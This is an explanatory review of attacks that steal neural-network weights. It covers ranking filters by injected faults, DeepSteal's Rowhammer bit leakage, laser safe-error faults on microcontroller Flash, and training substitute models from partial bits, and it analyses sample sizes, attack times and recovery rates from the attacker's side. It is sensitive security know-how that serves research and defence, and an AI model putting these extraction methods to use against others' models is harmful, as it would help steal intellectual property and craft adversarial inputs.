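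Recent results differ on how stable importance rankings are. In language models, *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compares the ranking of the surviving parts before and after pruning. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% of the network was removed, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after 50% was removed. Parts near the top and bottom changed rank the least. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) reports more stability in a network that models atoms. After the network was pruned from 256 channels to 128 and retrained, 14 of the top 16 channels were still in the top 16. An attacker could probably trust the top and bottom of a ranking more than its middle.

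### What replaces the missing output

Pruning researchers usually replace a missing output with zero. A skip on a chip may leave the output for the previous picture in memory instead. If the correct output is a, the replacement is r and the next layer multiplies this value by a weight w, the next layer's sum changes by w × (r − a). An invented example with two filters, each with w = 1, shows how much this can matter:

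| Filter | Output for the previous picture | Output for the current picture | Change if zero replaces it | Change if the old output stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.2 | 5.0 | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | +3.0 |

If a skipped computation leaves a zero, P looks important and Q looks useless, but the ranking reverses if it leaves the value from the previous picture. The second ranking is arguably more useful to an attacker here, because a copy of the network could replace P with a constant and lose very little. However, that result depends on the previous picture as well as the current one.

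It can also be hard to guess which replacement will do less harm. Morcos and colleagues removed growing sets of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing each channel's output with either zero or its average over the training images. The average did significantly more damage than zero, even though it is closer to what the next layer normally receives.

An attacker could make the leftover values more consistent by running the same image before every faulted inference, which would give each filter a fixed replacement value. These values would still differ between filters and would mostly not be zero, so results from pruning would not carry over directly.

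### Choosing inputs and doing without labels

A filter can matter a great deal for one class and hardly at all for the others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most units contribute mainly to a subset of classes. Suppose skipping a filter lowers accuracy on bags from 90% to 40% and does not affect the other nine classes. Overall accuracy falls by five points if the classes are equally common, but an attacker who tests only with pictures of shoes sees no effect.

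A filter's importance also varies from picture to picture. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, identified the filters to which the loss was unusually sensitive on each photograph that a network had misclassified. Switching off about 30 of these filters corrected 12% of the mistakes. The same filters presumably help with other photographs, since training would otherwise have changed them.

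A choice based on one set of inputs may fail on another. Ye and Zhang used one set of questions to choose which parts of two language models to prune, then tested those choices on a different set. In 20 comparisons with a fixed alternative, their choices did better in 7, the alternative did better in 6, and 7 were inconclusive. An attacker faces the same risk if their pictures differ from those the victim network normally receives.

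A lack of labels is less of a handicap, because the attacker can run the network on each picture with and without the fault and count how often its answer changes. For an attacker who wants fidelity, agreement with the unfaulted network is a better measure than accuracy. Suppose that, in 100 pictures, a skip turns six correct labels into wrong ones, four wrong labels into correct ones, and two wrong labels into different wrong ones. Accuracy falls by only two points, but agreement falls by 12.

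If the device outputs scores, the attacker can also detect changes that leave the label alone. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original scores p and the faulted scores q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(class) × ln[p(class) / q(class)]

If the scores for two classes change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.23, even though the label stays the same. The divergence is zero only when the scores do not change. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses this measure, which does not require correct answers, to test features inside language models.

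### How many pictures a ranking needs

An accuracy of p, measured on n random pictures, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 77% on 100 pictures, this is √(0.77 × 0.23/100) = 0.042, or about four percentage points. If skipping a filter lowers accuracy by two points, the drop is hard to distinguish from chance at that sample size.

The number of pictures needed depends on how certain the attacker wants to be. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With separate random pictures for the intact and the faulted network, that takes

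n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pictures in each condition. For a drop from 77% to 75% this comes to about 7,150, or roughly 230,000 faulted inferences for a layer of 32 filters. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two useless filters in a layer of that size would still appear to matter.

Using the same pictures in both conditions greatly reduces the number. Most pictures get the same label with and without the fault and therefore add no noise to the comparison. If the skip spoils a share b of the labels and corrects a share c, the number of pictures is

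n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

With b = 3% and c = 1%, the drop is again two points, but about 780 pictures are enough.

Using scores further reduces the number of pictures the attacker needs. Scores vary a lot between pictures because some are harder than others, but comparing each picture's score with and without the skip cancels most of this variation. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across pictures, and that a skip lowers them by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the difference. The attacker would need about 2,450 pictures per condition if the two conditions used different pictures, but about 50 if they used the same ones. The actual reduction depends on the network and on how coarsely the device rounds its scores.

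Gaine and colleagues used the same 100 pictures with and without faults, so their comparisons are paired. The largest drop in accuracy for a single filter is probably too big to be due to sampling chance. But 100 pictures are too few to reliably rank filters with drops of only one or two points, and many filters may be in that range if the network has more than it needs.

If half the injections miss, the average effect halves. A paired comparison then needs about twice as many pictures (about 1,560 instead of 780 in the example with labels), and a comparison on separate pictures needs about four times as many. A miss also leaves the output unchanged, just as skipping a useless filter does, so an attacker who cannot tell the two apart will underrate any filter that is hard to hit. Timing the run might help the attacker distinguish them, because a run that skips a filter should finish sooner.

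Engineers who test networks for reliability have a similar sampling problem because they cannot try every fault. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) point out that flipping the same bit can be harmless or disastrous depending on the number stored there. They group numbers that react similarly and sample more from the groups that are common and hard to predict, which cuts the number of injections needed by a factor of up to 72. The method needs full access to the network's internal values, so it would not help someone attacking an unknown model.

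### Damage from faults in the weights

There is little direct evidence on whether the damage from skips matches independent measures of importance, but researchers have made that comparison for faults in weights. In *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025) injected simulated bit-flips into two image networks, AlexNet and VGG16. They chose the weights at random, by size, or by layer-wise relevance propagation. This last method divides credit for the network's output backwards through the layers, so an input supplying 60% of a neuron's sum gets 60% of that neuron's credit.

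In both networks, accuracy fell most when the faults hit the weights with the highest relevance. Faults in the largest weights did moderate damage, and faults in random weights did the least. These faults resemble skips because the algorithm flips a bit in the exponent of a 32-bit floating-point number, which divides a weight of ordinary size by 2⁶⁴ and effectively removes it.

Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023) found a similar link in *ISimDL*. Simulated faults were up to 15 times as likely to be harmful when they were placed using importance scores as when they were placed at random.

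Both experiments start from known importance and predict damage. An attacker has to reason in the opposite direction, and damage can have other causes, such as the format in which the network stores its numbers. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, aimed electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held blocks of weights from several image networks. The pulses changed about 6% to 8% of the bits in every format. Without faults, VGG-11 labels about 68% of test pictures correctly in all four formats, and ResNet-50 labels 75% correctly with 8-bit integers. With one damaged block, accuracy was as follows:

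| Network and number format | Block near the front | Block in the middle | Block near the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |

The middle of VGG-11 looks vital in 32-bit floating point and dispensable in 8-bit integers, although the network computes nearly the same function in both. In the 32-bit version, a pulse turned about 1.3% of the weights in a block into "not a number", a code for an undefined result. Any sum that includes such a value is also undefined, so the error spreads through the network. Other weights grew to around 10³⁸. An 8-bit weight stays between −128 and 127 however its bits change.

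The front and middle blocks also differ in how much of a layer they cover. Most of VGG-11's weights are in one very large fully connected layer. Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse on a middle block damages only about 0.6% of that layer's weights, whereas the front block contains the first few convolutional layers in full. As with early exits, the damage can be attributed only to a whole group of weights, and here the groups are very unequal.

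Number format should matter much less for a clean skip, which leaves the weights unchanged and replaces an output with zero or an older output of normal size. It becomes important when a fault is not clean, as with the infinities Alkema found after clock glitches. In a floating-point network, one such value can ruin the answer whichever neuron it comes from, so the damage is almost no evidence of that neuron's importance. The 8-bit networks common on microcontrollers limit the size of any single wrong value, which makes them more suitable for ranking filters by the effects of faults.

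## Copying a model from part of its weights: DeepSteal

Knowing which filters matter helps an attacker only if part of a network's weights is enough to build a good copy. The main evidence that part can be enough comes from an attack on a PC rather than a microcontroller. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) read the most significant bit of about 90% of an image network's weights, or roughly 11% of all the bits, and used these bits to train a substitute model. On CIFAR-10, the substitute labelled 89.59% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 93.16% for the victim and 73.18% for a substitute trained without leaked bits.

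In DeepSteal, the attacker runs an ordinary program on the machine that hosts the victim network, as another customer of the same cloud service might, and needs no physical access to the hardware. The attacker knows the network's architecture and has 4,096 of its 50,000 training pictures, with labels, but cannot see its outputs. Ranking filters by skipping them requires those outputs, so DeepSteal does not combine directly with the approach that Gaine and colleagues suggest.

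### How a fault reveals a stored bit

Attackers usually use Rowhammer to corrupt someone else's data, but Rakin and colleagues used it to read data. This works because whether a weak memory cell flips depends on what its neighbours contain. A weak cell that holds 0 is likely to flip when the cells directly above and below it both hold 1.

The attacker owns the weak cell and the cell on one side of it, while the cell on the other side holds a bit of the victim's data. The attacker stores a 0 in the weak cell and a 1 in their own neighbouring cell, then repeatedly accesses the rows on either side. If the weak cell flips, the victim's bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. The only error is in the attacker's own memory, so the victim's weights stay intact and the network keeps working normally.

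An earlier attack, RAMBleed, stole cryptographic keys in this way, but it needed a copy of the secret on both sides of the weak cell. DeepSteal needs only one copy, which matters because neural network software seldom keeps two copies of the weights.

Only about one memory cell in 6,000 on their test machine was weak, so each round of the attack revealed few bits. After 4,000 rounds, which took about ten days, they had recovered 90% of the most significant bits of ResNet-18's 11 million weights. In separate tests on four memory modules, about 96% of the bits they read were correct. These experiments used DDR3 memory. The researchers expect the newer DDR4 to leak at a similar rate despite its built-in protection, but they did not test this.

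### From known bits to a range

Each known bit halves the range of values a weight can have, provided that the attacker also knows every bit to its left. Take the weight from the earlier example, 0.40, which the chip stores as 51, or 00110011 in bits:

| Known bits | Possible values | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
| 00 | 0 to 63 | 31.5 |
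| 001 | 32 to 63 | 47.5 |
| 0011 | 48 to 63 | 55.5 |
| All eight | 51 | 51 |

A bit on the right is almost useless by itself. If the attacker knows only that the last bit is 1, the weight could be any odd number from −127 to 127. Rakin and colleagues therefore discarded any bit that had an unknown bit to its left.

### Training within the ranges

An attacker has to use training to fill in the missing information, rather than choosing the missing bits at random. When Hector and colleagues chose them at random for a small convolutional network, with at least 90% of the most significant bits known, the copy's accuracy was only 26%.

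Rakin and colleagues treat each weight according to which of its bits they know. If they know all eight, they fix the weight at its exact value. If they know only the first few, they start the weight in the middle of the range those bits allow and keep it near there during training. If they don't know the most significant bit, they start the weight at a random value and train it normally.

The training program looks for the weights that minimise

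average of L(f(x, W), y) + λ × Σₗ ‖Wˡ − Wˡ_mean‖

where

- x is a training picture and y is its correct label.
- W stands for all the substitute's weights, and f(x, W) for the scores it gives to picture x.
- L is the cross-entropy loss, −ln(score of the correct class), which the program averages over the training pictures.
- Wˡ is the table of weights in layer l, and Wˡ_mean is a table of the same shape with the middle of each weight's range, (minimum + maximum)/2.
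- ‖ ‖ is the overall size of the differences between the two tables, and Σₗ adds these up over all the layers.
- λ sets the strength of this second term, the penalty. It is zero for weights without a known range.

Suppose a weight is 51 and the attacker knows only that its first two bits are 0. The attacker's copy of the weight starts at 31.5, the middle of the possible range from 0 to 63. If a larger value fits the training pictures better, an update might move it to 40, and the penalty then pulls it back a little towards the middle. If a later update takes it to 70, the program resets it to 63, the largest value that begins with two zeros. For the last few rounds of training, the researchers switch off both the penalty and the limits and adjust the weights in small steps.

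The weight may well finish at 44 or 38 instead of 51, because the procedure optimizes only for correct labels on the training pictures and weights of about the right size. The penalty even pulls this weight away from 51. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that it does little harm, because λ is only about 0.0001 and the cross-entropy has more influence on the final weights. They also update the ranges and their middles during training, using the current weights, but give no formula for this.

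If the attacker has only the most significant bits, every weight with a known sign starts at either 63.5 or −64.5. The starting network has mostly correct signs but no information about the weights' sizes, which it has to learn from 4,096 pictures. This works better than one might expect.

The researchers tested the penalty by training without it on the bits from 3,000 rounds. The ResNet-18 copy reached 78.81% without the penalty and 86.32% with it. The copy of VGG-11, an older and much larger network, reached 78.65% without it and 81.03% with it. The leaked bits therefore help even with ordinary training, and the penalty adds about 7.5 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for VGG-11.

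### How good the copies were

Besides accuracy and fidelity, Rakin and colleagues measured how well the copy helps an attacker fool the victim. They used the copy to make adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes chosen to cause a wrong label, and showed them to the victim. The lower the victim's accuracy on these pictures, the more useful the copy. The results for CIFAR-10, with 90% of the most significant bits, were as follows:

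| Network | Attacker's knowledge | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Architecture only | 73.18% | 74.29% | 61.33% |
| ResNet-18 | Architecture and leaked bits | 89.59% | 91.60% | 1.61% |
| ResNet-18 | Everything | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-34 | Architecture only | 72.22% | 72.85% | 62.69% |
| ResNet-34 | Architecture and leaked bits | 90.16% | 91.80% | 1.03% |
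| ResNet-34 | Everything | 93.11% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-11 | Architecture only | 70.76% | 72.06% | 61.19% |
| VGG-11 | Architecture and leaked bits | 81.56% | 83.33% | 18.55% |
| VGG-11 | Everything | 89.96% | 100% | 4.63% |

The leaked bits closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between the baseline and the victim for the two ResNets, but only 56% for VGG-11. The ResNet-18 copy also repeats at least 29% of the victim's errors. Its fidelity is two points higher than its accuracy, so both networks must give the same wrong label to at least 2% of the pictures, and the victim mislabels about 7%.

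The most impressive result is that adversarial examples made with the ResNet copies worked almost as well as ones made with the victim's own weights. They were much less effective against a ResNet-18 that had already been trained on such examples (adversarial training). That model labelled 76.78% of them correctly, compared with 80.42% when the attacker had no leaked bits.

The baseline may make the leak look more valuable than it is. For a larger network, Wide-ResNet-28, Rakin and colleagues list an accuracy of 87.7% for a method that enlarges a small data set by altering its images and uses no leaked bits. Their copy of that network reached 91.93%, a gain of about four points, compared with 16 to 18 points in the ResNet comparisons.

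How much the leaked bits help also depends on the task. For photographs in 100 classes, they raised the copy's accuracy from 32.81% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the victim. For German traffic signs, the copy made without leaked bits already reached 98.67%, close to the victim's 99.05%, so the bits could add little accuracy. They still made the adversarial examples more effective, reducing the victim's accuracy on them from 68.28% to 43.5%.

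An attacker can also use leaked bits in place of data. With the bits from 4,000 rounds and 2% of the training pictures, the ResNet-18 copy reached 79.21%, better than the baseline with four times as many pictures.

### How partial the leak can be

Rakin and colleagues also give results for smaller leaks from ResNet-18:

| Most significant bits known | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy on adversarial examples |
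|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.18% | 74.29% | 61.33% |
| 60% | 76.61% | 77.56% | 50.40% |
| 80% | 86.93% | 88.51% | 8.13% |
| 90% | 89.59% | 91.60% | 1.61% |

The first 60% of the bits add only about three points of accuracy, and the next 20% add ten. This may be because a weighted sum is accurate only when most of the weights have the right sign. If an attacker knows 60% of the signs and guesses the rest, one weight in five starts with the wrong sign, compared with one in 20 if the attacker knows 90%.

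This is discouraging for an attacker who hopes to stop early, at least when the known bits are scattered across the whole network. Concentrating the same number of bits in a few filters might work better, because nearly all the signs in those filters would be right, or worse, because the weights in the other filters would have to be learned entirely from the training pictures.

Extra bits from the same weights did not always help either. After 4,000 rounds, Rakin and colleagues had every bit of more than half the weights in each layer of ResNet-18. Using all the bits they could place gave slightly less accurate copies of the ResNets than using the most significant bits alone (89.05% against 89.59% for ResNet-18, and 88.17% against 90.16% for ResNet-34). Only the copy of VGG-11 improved, from 81.56% to 84.59%. After 1,500 rounds, using the most significant bits alone was better for all three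 networks. The researchers attributed this to the penalty constraining the weights too strictly when little is known about them.

In a simulation with ResNet-18, making up to 5% of the leaked bits wrong had a negligible effect. Accuracy stayed stable even at 10%, although the adversarial examples gradually became less effective as the error rate rose.

### Whether it matters which weights leak

DeepSteal does not answer this question. The leak was nearly uniform across ResNet-18's 21 layers, with at least 88% of the most significant bits known in each. Rakin and colleagues compared different numbers of rounds, and compared knowing only the most significant bits with knowing all bits, but they never compared one set of layers or filters with another. They chose which bits to target first by position within the weight, which an attacker can do without measuring anything.

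The closest evidence comes from defences that hide part of a network in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that other programs cannot read. Running a whole network there is slow, so developers leave some weights outside. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) compares schemes that hide the layers nearest the output, the layers nearest the input, randomly chosen layers in between, or the largest weights. *TEESlice* (2024) extends the comparison to attackers who already have a similar public model.

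The choice between these schemes matters because some weights are more useful to a thief than others. *TensorShield* (2025) reports that the protection from hiding early or late layers varies a great deal between networks and data sets. Its method selects critical blocks of weights separately for each case. With those blocks hidden, a thief's copy was only 1.03 times as accurate as with the entire network hidden.

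This supports the idea that some weights are more useful to an attacker than others, but it doesn't establish what Gaine and colleagues suggest. The defender has full access to the network when picking the blocks, while an attacker would have to find them from outside. And an attacker who gains little without the critical blocks might also gain little from those blocks alone.

### Partial leaks since DeepSteal

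Later researchers have obtained partial weights in other ways and used them for other purposes. Hector and colleagues applied the same training to networks for microcontrollers. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) also starts from partly recovered weights and ranks them by size, but does so to find the bits that do the most damage when flipped, not to copy the network.

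The most recent work simulates power analysis, in which an attacker records a chip's power consumption and works out which weights best explain it. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026) simulated this attack on whole trained networks, with perfect measurements. They found that a copy with similar accuracy needs far fewer recordings than exact weights do, which agrees with DeepSteal. However, the number of recordings needed rose roughly exponentially with depth. A simple eight-layer network needed 5,000 and VGG-11 needed 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, even the first layer needed more than ten million recordings.

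Qaiss and colleagues point out that earlier attacks of this kind recovered only a few weights, typically from the first layers. To analyse a deep layer, the attacker must know its inputs, which requires good copies of all the layers before it. So an attacker who knew that a particular deep filter was important still couldn't go straight to it. Rowhammer doesn't have this restriction, because it reads stored bits directly, whichever layer they belong to.

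## Recovering bits from faults that change nothing

DeepSteal's method can't read a microcontroller's Flash, but Hector and colleagues use a laser to get similar partial knowledge of the weights. While the processor reads a weight from Flash, the laser forces one bit of it to 1, and the attacker checks whether the network's scores differ from those of a normal run on the same input. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* that such a fault affects only the value being read. The stored weight stays intact, so the attacker can go straight on to the next bit.

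This is a safe-error attack, which cryptographers devised to recover secret keys. The attacker forces a key bit to 1. If the encrypted message comes out wrong, the bit was 0, and if it comes out right, the bit was already 1. The attacker can infer a 1 from a correct message only if every key bit affects the result. Many weights in a neural network have no visible effect on the output for a given input, so the output can stay the same even if the bit was 0.

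### Two explanations for an unchanged output

There are three possible cases:

| Original bit | Bit after the fault | Scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Changed | The bit was 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Unchanged | Undecided |
| 1 | 1 | Unchanged | Undecided |

If setting a bit to 1 changes the scores, the bit must have been 0. If the scores stay the same, the fault is called silent, and either the bit was already 1, or it was 0 and changing the weight made no visible difference on that input. A silent fault therefore doesn't separate a weight's value from its importance.

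The less a weight matters, the less a silent fault says about its value. Suppose that half of all bits are 0, and that a share m of these can be forced to 1 without any visible effect. Then

P(bit is 1, given no change) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m) = 1 / (1 + m)

For weights with a strong effect on the scores, m might be 5%, and a silent fault then means the bit is 1 with 95% probability. At m = 50%, the probability is 67%. If the weights never affect the scores, m is 100% and the probability stays at the attacker's initial 50%.

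The attacker also cannot infer that a weight is unimportant because a fault leaves the output unchanged. Forcing the most significant bit to 1 never changes a negative weight, so this inference would dismiss all the negative weights, usually about half of the network's weights.

An attacker who could also force the same bit to 0 would not have this problem, because exactly one of the two faults would alter the weight. If either fault changed the scores, the attacker would learn the bit, and if neither did, the weight would have no visible effect on that input. But the laser fault in Flash works in only one direction. Hector and colleagues note that a laser can force bits either way in SRAM, a common type of RAM, but doubt that an attacker could reliably find all the right spots.

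Even a visible fault is a poor measure of a weight's importance. Forcing the most significant bit of 51 to 1 lowers the weight by 128. The bits of −51 are 11001101, and forcing any one of them to 1 raises the weight by at most 32. The positive weight therefore tends to look more important, although both have the same magnitude, because the fault changes it more.

The choice of input can also be misleading. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the outermost pixels are almost always black. Their weights are multiplied by zero, so faults in those weights have no effect on ordinary digits. Random noise makes the same pixels bright, so the faults can become visible and the attacker can learn bits of weights that contribute nothing to reading real digits.

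### Inputs with uncertain predictions

Hector and colleagues simulated the attack on a fully connected network for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They reproduced the integer arithmetic of a real microcontroller, including the rounding of the scores. Many simulations store the weights as 8-bit integers but calculate in floating point. The researchers found that the attack recovers most bits easily in these simulations, so they probably overstate the danger to real devices.

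How many bits leak depends heavily on the input. The researchers call a prediction certain if one class has the maximum score of 127 and all the others score 0, and uncertain if at least two classes have a score above 0. They compared thousands of test pictures of each kind:

| Network | Prediction | Accuracy | Pictures that reveal no bits | Average bits revealed per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
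| Dense | Certain | 98.2% | 47.65% | 131 |
| Dense | Uncertain | 68.07% | 0% | 8,438 |
| Convolutional | Certain | 92.23% | 14.23% | 1,656 |
| Convolutional | Uncertain | 57.07% | 0% | 55,388 |

An uncertain picture reveals 64 times as many bits of the dense network as a certain one, and 33 times as many bits of the convolutional network. But most ordinary pictures are certain. The overall accuracies of 94.94% and 79.4% imply that about 89% of the digits and 64% of the CIFAR-10 pictures are.

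Rounding explains much of the difference. With two classes, the network calculates the losing class's score from the gap g between the two logits:

score = 127 / (1 + e^g)

If the gap is 8, the score is 0.04, which rounds to 0. A fault that reduces the gap to 7 raises the score to 0.12, which still rounds to 0. If the gap is 1, the score is 34. A fault a tenth as strong reduces the gap to 0.9 and raises the score to 37, so an attacker would notice this fault but miss the stronger one.

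Hector and colleagues explain the effect with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and they found that it is much larger for uncertain predictions. This fits the formula above. If p is a class's share of the total score, the slope of p with respect to the gap has magnitude p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

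Gradients are only a rough guide, though, because they describe small changes, while forcing the most significant bit moves a weight by half its range. The loss also has a steep gradient when the network is confidently wrong, even though its rounded scores are just as hard to move as when it is confidently right.

The share of certain pictures that revealed nothing about a layer did not vary consistently with depth. In the convolutional network, it was 14% for the first layer and 80% for the third. In the dense network, it was 97% for the first layer and 49% for the last.

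An attacker with few training pictures needs another source of inputs that the network is uncertain about. Random noise worked well for the dense network, which made uncertain predictions on 90% of 5,000 random inputs. It failed for the convolutional network, which gave nearly all of them the same label with full certainty.

For that network, the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search for inputs that produce target scores, such as 80 for one class and 47 for another. The algorithm starts with noise. In each round, it keeps mostly the inputs whose scores come closest to the target, swaps halves between some of them and adds noise to others. The attacker needs only the device's scores for this, and the inputs don't have to look like real pictures, so they are easier to produce than a substitute for the training data. The researchers admit that their version has too many settings to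 choose by hand.

### A rule for the undecided bits

This attack can prove that a bit is 0 but not that it is 1, however good the inputs are. With 5,000 crafted inputs, Hector and colleagues recovered 47.05% of all the bits in the convolutional network. If about half of the bits are 0, that is nearly all the attack can recover.

To identify the bits that were 1, they assumed that whenever a fault proved a bit was 0, every undecided bit to its left was 1. Forcing a bit further to the left from 0 to 1 changes the weight by more, so if the smaller change had a visible effect, the larger one should have too. When no effect appeared, the best explanation is that the bit was already 1.

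Their example is a weight of 125:

| Value of the bit | −128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 125 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proved by faults | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
| After applying the rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |

The two proven zeros leave a range of 0 to 125. The rule fills in five more bits, after which the weight must be 124 or 125. (The researchers count six known bits at the end, but there are seven.)

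Across the convolutional network, the rule raised the share of recovered bits from 47.05% to 80.1%, so about two fifths of the recovered bits are guesses. Fewer than 1% of the guessed bits were wrong after 150 inputs for the convolutional network and 300 for the dense one.

The rule can fail on the most significant bit, because forcing that bit to 1 lowers the weight, while forcing any other bit raises it. Suppose a ReLU neuron's sum is just below zero, so its output is 0. Raising a positive weight by 2 may lift the sum above zero and change the scores, but lowering it by 128 pushes the sum further down and leaves the output at 0. The attacker would then wrongly conclude that the weight is negative. An input that gives the neuron a positive sum would expose the mistake, which may be why the error rate falls so quickly as the attacker adds inputs.

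With the rule, 150 crafted inputs were enough to recover 80% of the most significant bits in the convolutional network, and 1,500 were enough to recover 90%. More inputs added very little.

Bits are especially likely to be missing from small negative weights, which are common because trained weights tend to cluster around zero. To tell that a weight is negative, the attacker needs a visible fault in one of its other bits. The bits of −1 are 11111111, so forcing any of them to 1 changes nothing. The only zero in −2 is the last bit, and forcing it to 1 changes the weight by the smallest possible step. If all eight faults in a weight are silent, the weight either has no visible effect on the inputs tried or, probably, is a small negative number.

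### The laser experiment

All the results so far come from simulation. *Congratulations to Kevin Hector for his Best Paper award* (2024), a news item from CEA, the French research organisation where Hector did this work, links the recovery of "approximately 80%" of a network's bits to laser faults. But the matching figure in the paper, 80.1%, is for the simulated attack on the convolutional network.

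Hector and colleagues carried out the attack with a real laser, but on a much smaller network for MNIST digits. With 15 crafted inputs they recovered 90% of the most significant bits, and the faults were perfectly repeatable. They had full access to the network and added a signal to the program that showed when it was loading the targeted weight.

Dumont and colleagues note that a real laser pulse can also affect two neighbouring bits, not just the intended one. A change in the scores then proves only that at least one of the two was 0.

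The researchers report that the complete attack took three hours. Their formula for the duration is

time = number of inputs × number of bits × time for one inference

The paper used 15 inputs, and each inference took 0.15 seconds. It describes the network as having two layers of "50 - 10 neurons". Taken literally, this means about 3,000 eight-bit parameters, for which the formula gives 15 hours instead of three.

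The discrepancy disappears with the description in Dumont and colleagues, who used the same network. There, 50 is the number of inputs to the network, which come from compressing each picture. It has one hidden layer of 10 neurons and an output layer of 10 neurons:

(50 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 10 + 10) = 620 parameters, or 4,960 bits

15 × 4,960 × 0.15 seconds = 11,160 seconds, or 3.1 hours

The formula counts only faulted inferences, not the normal runs that the attacker needs for comparison and for crafting the inputs. But it assumes that the attacker tests every bit on every input, when the attacker could stop testing a bit after proving that it is 0.

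Hector and colleagues add that attacking only the most significant bits would take about 20 minutes. The arithmetic is right, but the attacker could not use the guessing rule, which needs faults in the other bits, so every negative weight would remain undecided.

The attacker could assume that the bit is 1 whenever a fault is silent. Dumont and colleagues did this in an earlier simulation on a dense network with 109,000 parameters, and recovered 91.9% of the most significant bits using 500 random inputs. This assumption can make a positive weight negative, but never the reverse. Roughly half of the weights are probably positive, so the assumption may have given the wrong sign to about one positive weight in six.

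The same attack with a laser would be very slow. Testing one bit of each parameter on 500 inputs takes about 55 million faulted inferences. At 0.15 seconds each, they would take 95 days, and a network of this size would take more than 0.15 seconds per run on the same chip.

### What the copies say about silent weights

Hector and colleagues used the bits from their simulations to train copies with DeepSteal's loss function and 8% of the original training pictures. They give results for four levels of recovery. As with DeepSteal, a lower figure in the last column is better for the attacker.

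| Network | Most significant bits known | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | At least 90% | 75.27% | 85.58% | 1.83% |
| Convolutional | At least 80% | 69.36% | 77.00% | 5.55% |
| Convolutional | At least 70% | 54.59% | 61.10% | 12.99% |
| Convolutional | At least 60% | 40.55% | 44.66% | 34.84% |
| Dense | At least 90% | 92.93% | 96.44% | 0.0% |
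| Dense | At least 80% | 92.09% | 95.48% | 0.01% |
| Dense | At least 70% | 90.52% | 93.66% | 0.1% |
| Dense | At least 60% | 64.50% | 66.56% | 12.50% |

The best convolutional copy is about four points less accurate than its victim, which reaches 79.4%. It also repeats at least half of the victim's mistakes, since its fidelity is ten points higher than its accuracy and the victim mislabels about 21% of the pictures.

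Accuracy drops by 35 points when the share of known bits falls from 90% to 60%. The researchers do not explain how they produced the lower levels, so the drop may not mean that the silent weights were important. They may have stopped the attack after fewer inputs, in which case the missing bits belong to weights whose faults were silent on those inputs. The recovery rates of 80% after 150 inputs and 90% after 1,500 make this plausible but do not confirm it. If they instead deleted recovered bits at random, the drop is not evidence about silent weights in particular.

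Even if the first explanation is right, the training method complicates any test of whether the silent weights are unimportant. It starts every weight without recovered bits at a random value, so the copy replaces a correct weight with a wrong one, which may be large. A fairer test would start the silent weights near zero. This is also a sensible guess for a weight with eight silent faults, since it probably either has no visible effect or is slightly below zero.

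In DeepSteal, the missing bits depended on which memory cells happened to be weak and had little to do with the weights. The ResNet-18 copy lost only 13 points between 90% and 60%, with almost the same number of training pictures. The convolutional network lost more than ResNet-18, but we would expect it to lose less if silent weights were unimportant. The two networks are very different, though, so this is weak evidence.

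### Setting all the silent bits to zero

Ren's thesis contains a more direct test, although its aim was to recover weights. In simulation, Ren forced each bit to 0 and measured the network's accuracy on a set of test examples. If accuracy fell, the bit must have been 1. If it did not, Ren assumed the bit was 0, but acknowledged that the weight might not be sensitive enough for the change to lower accuracy.

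The two networks were tiny, one with 70 weights that classified irises into three species and one with 490 weights that classified wines. With perfect faults, Ren recovered 81.1% of the bits in the iris network and 79.0% in the wine network.

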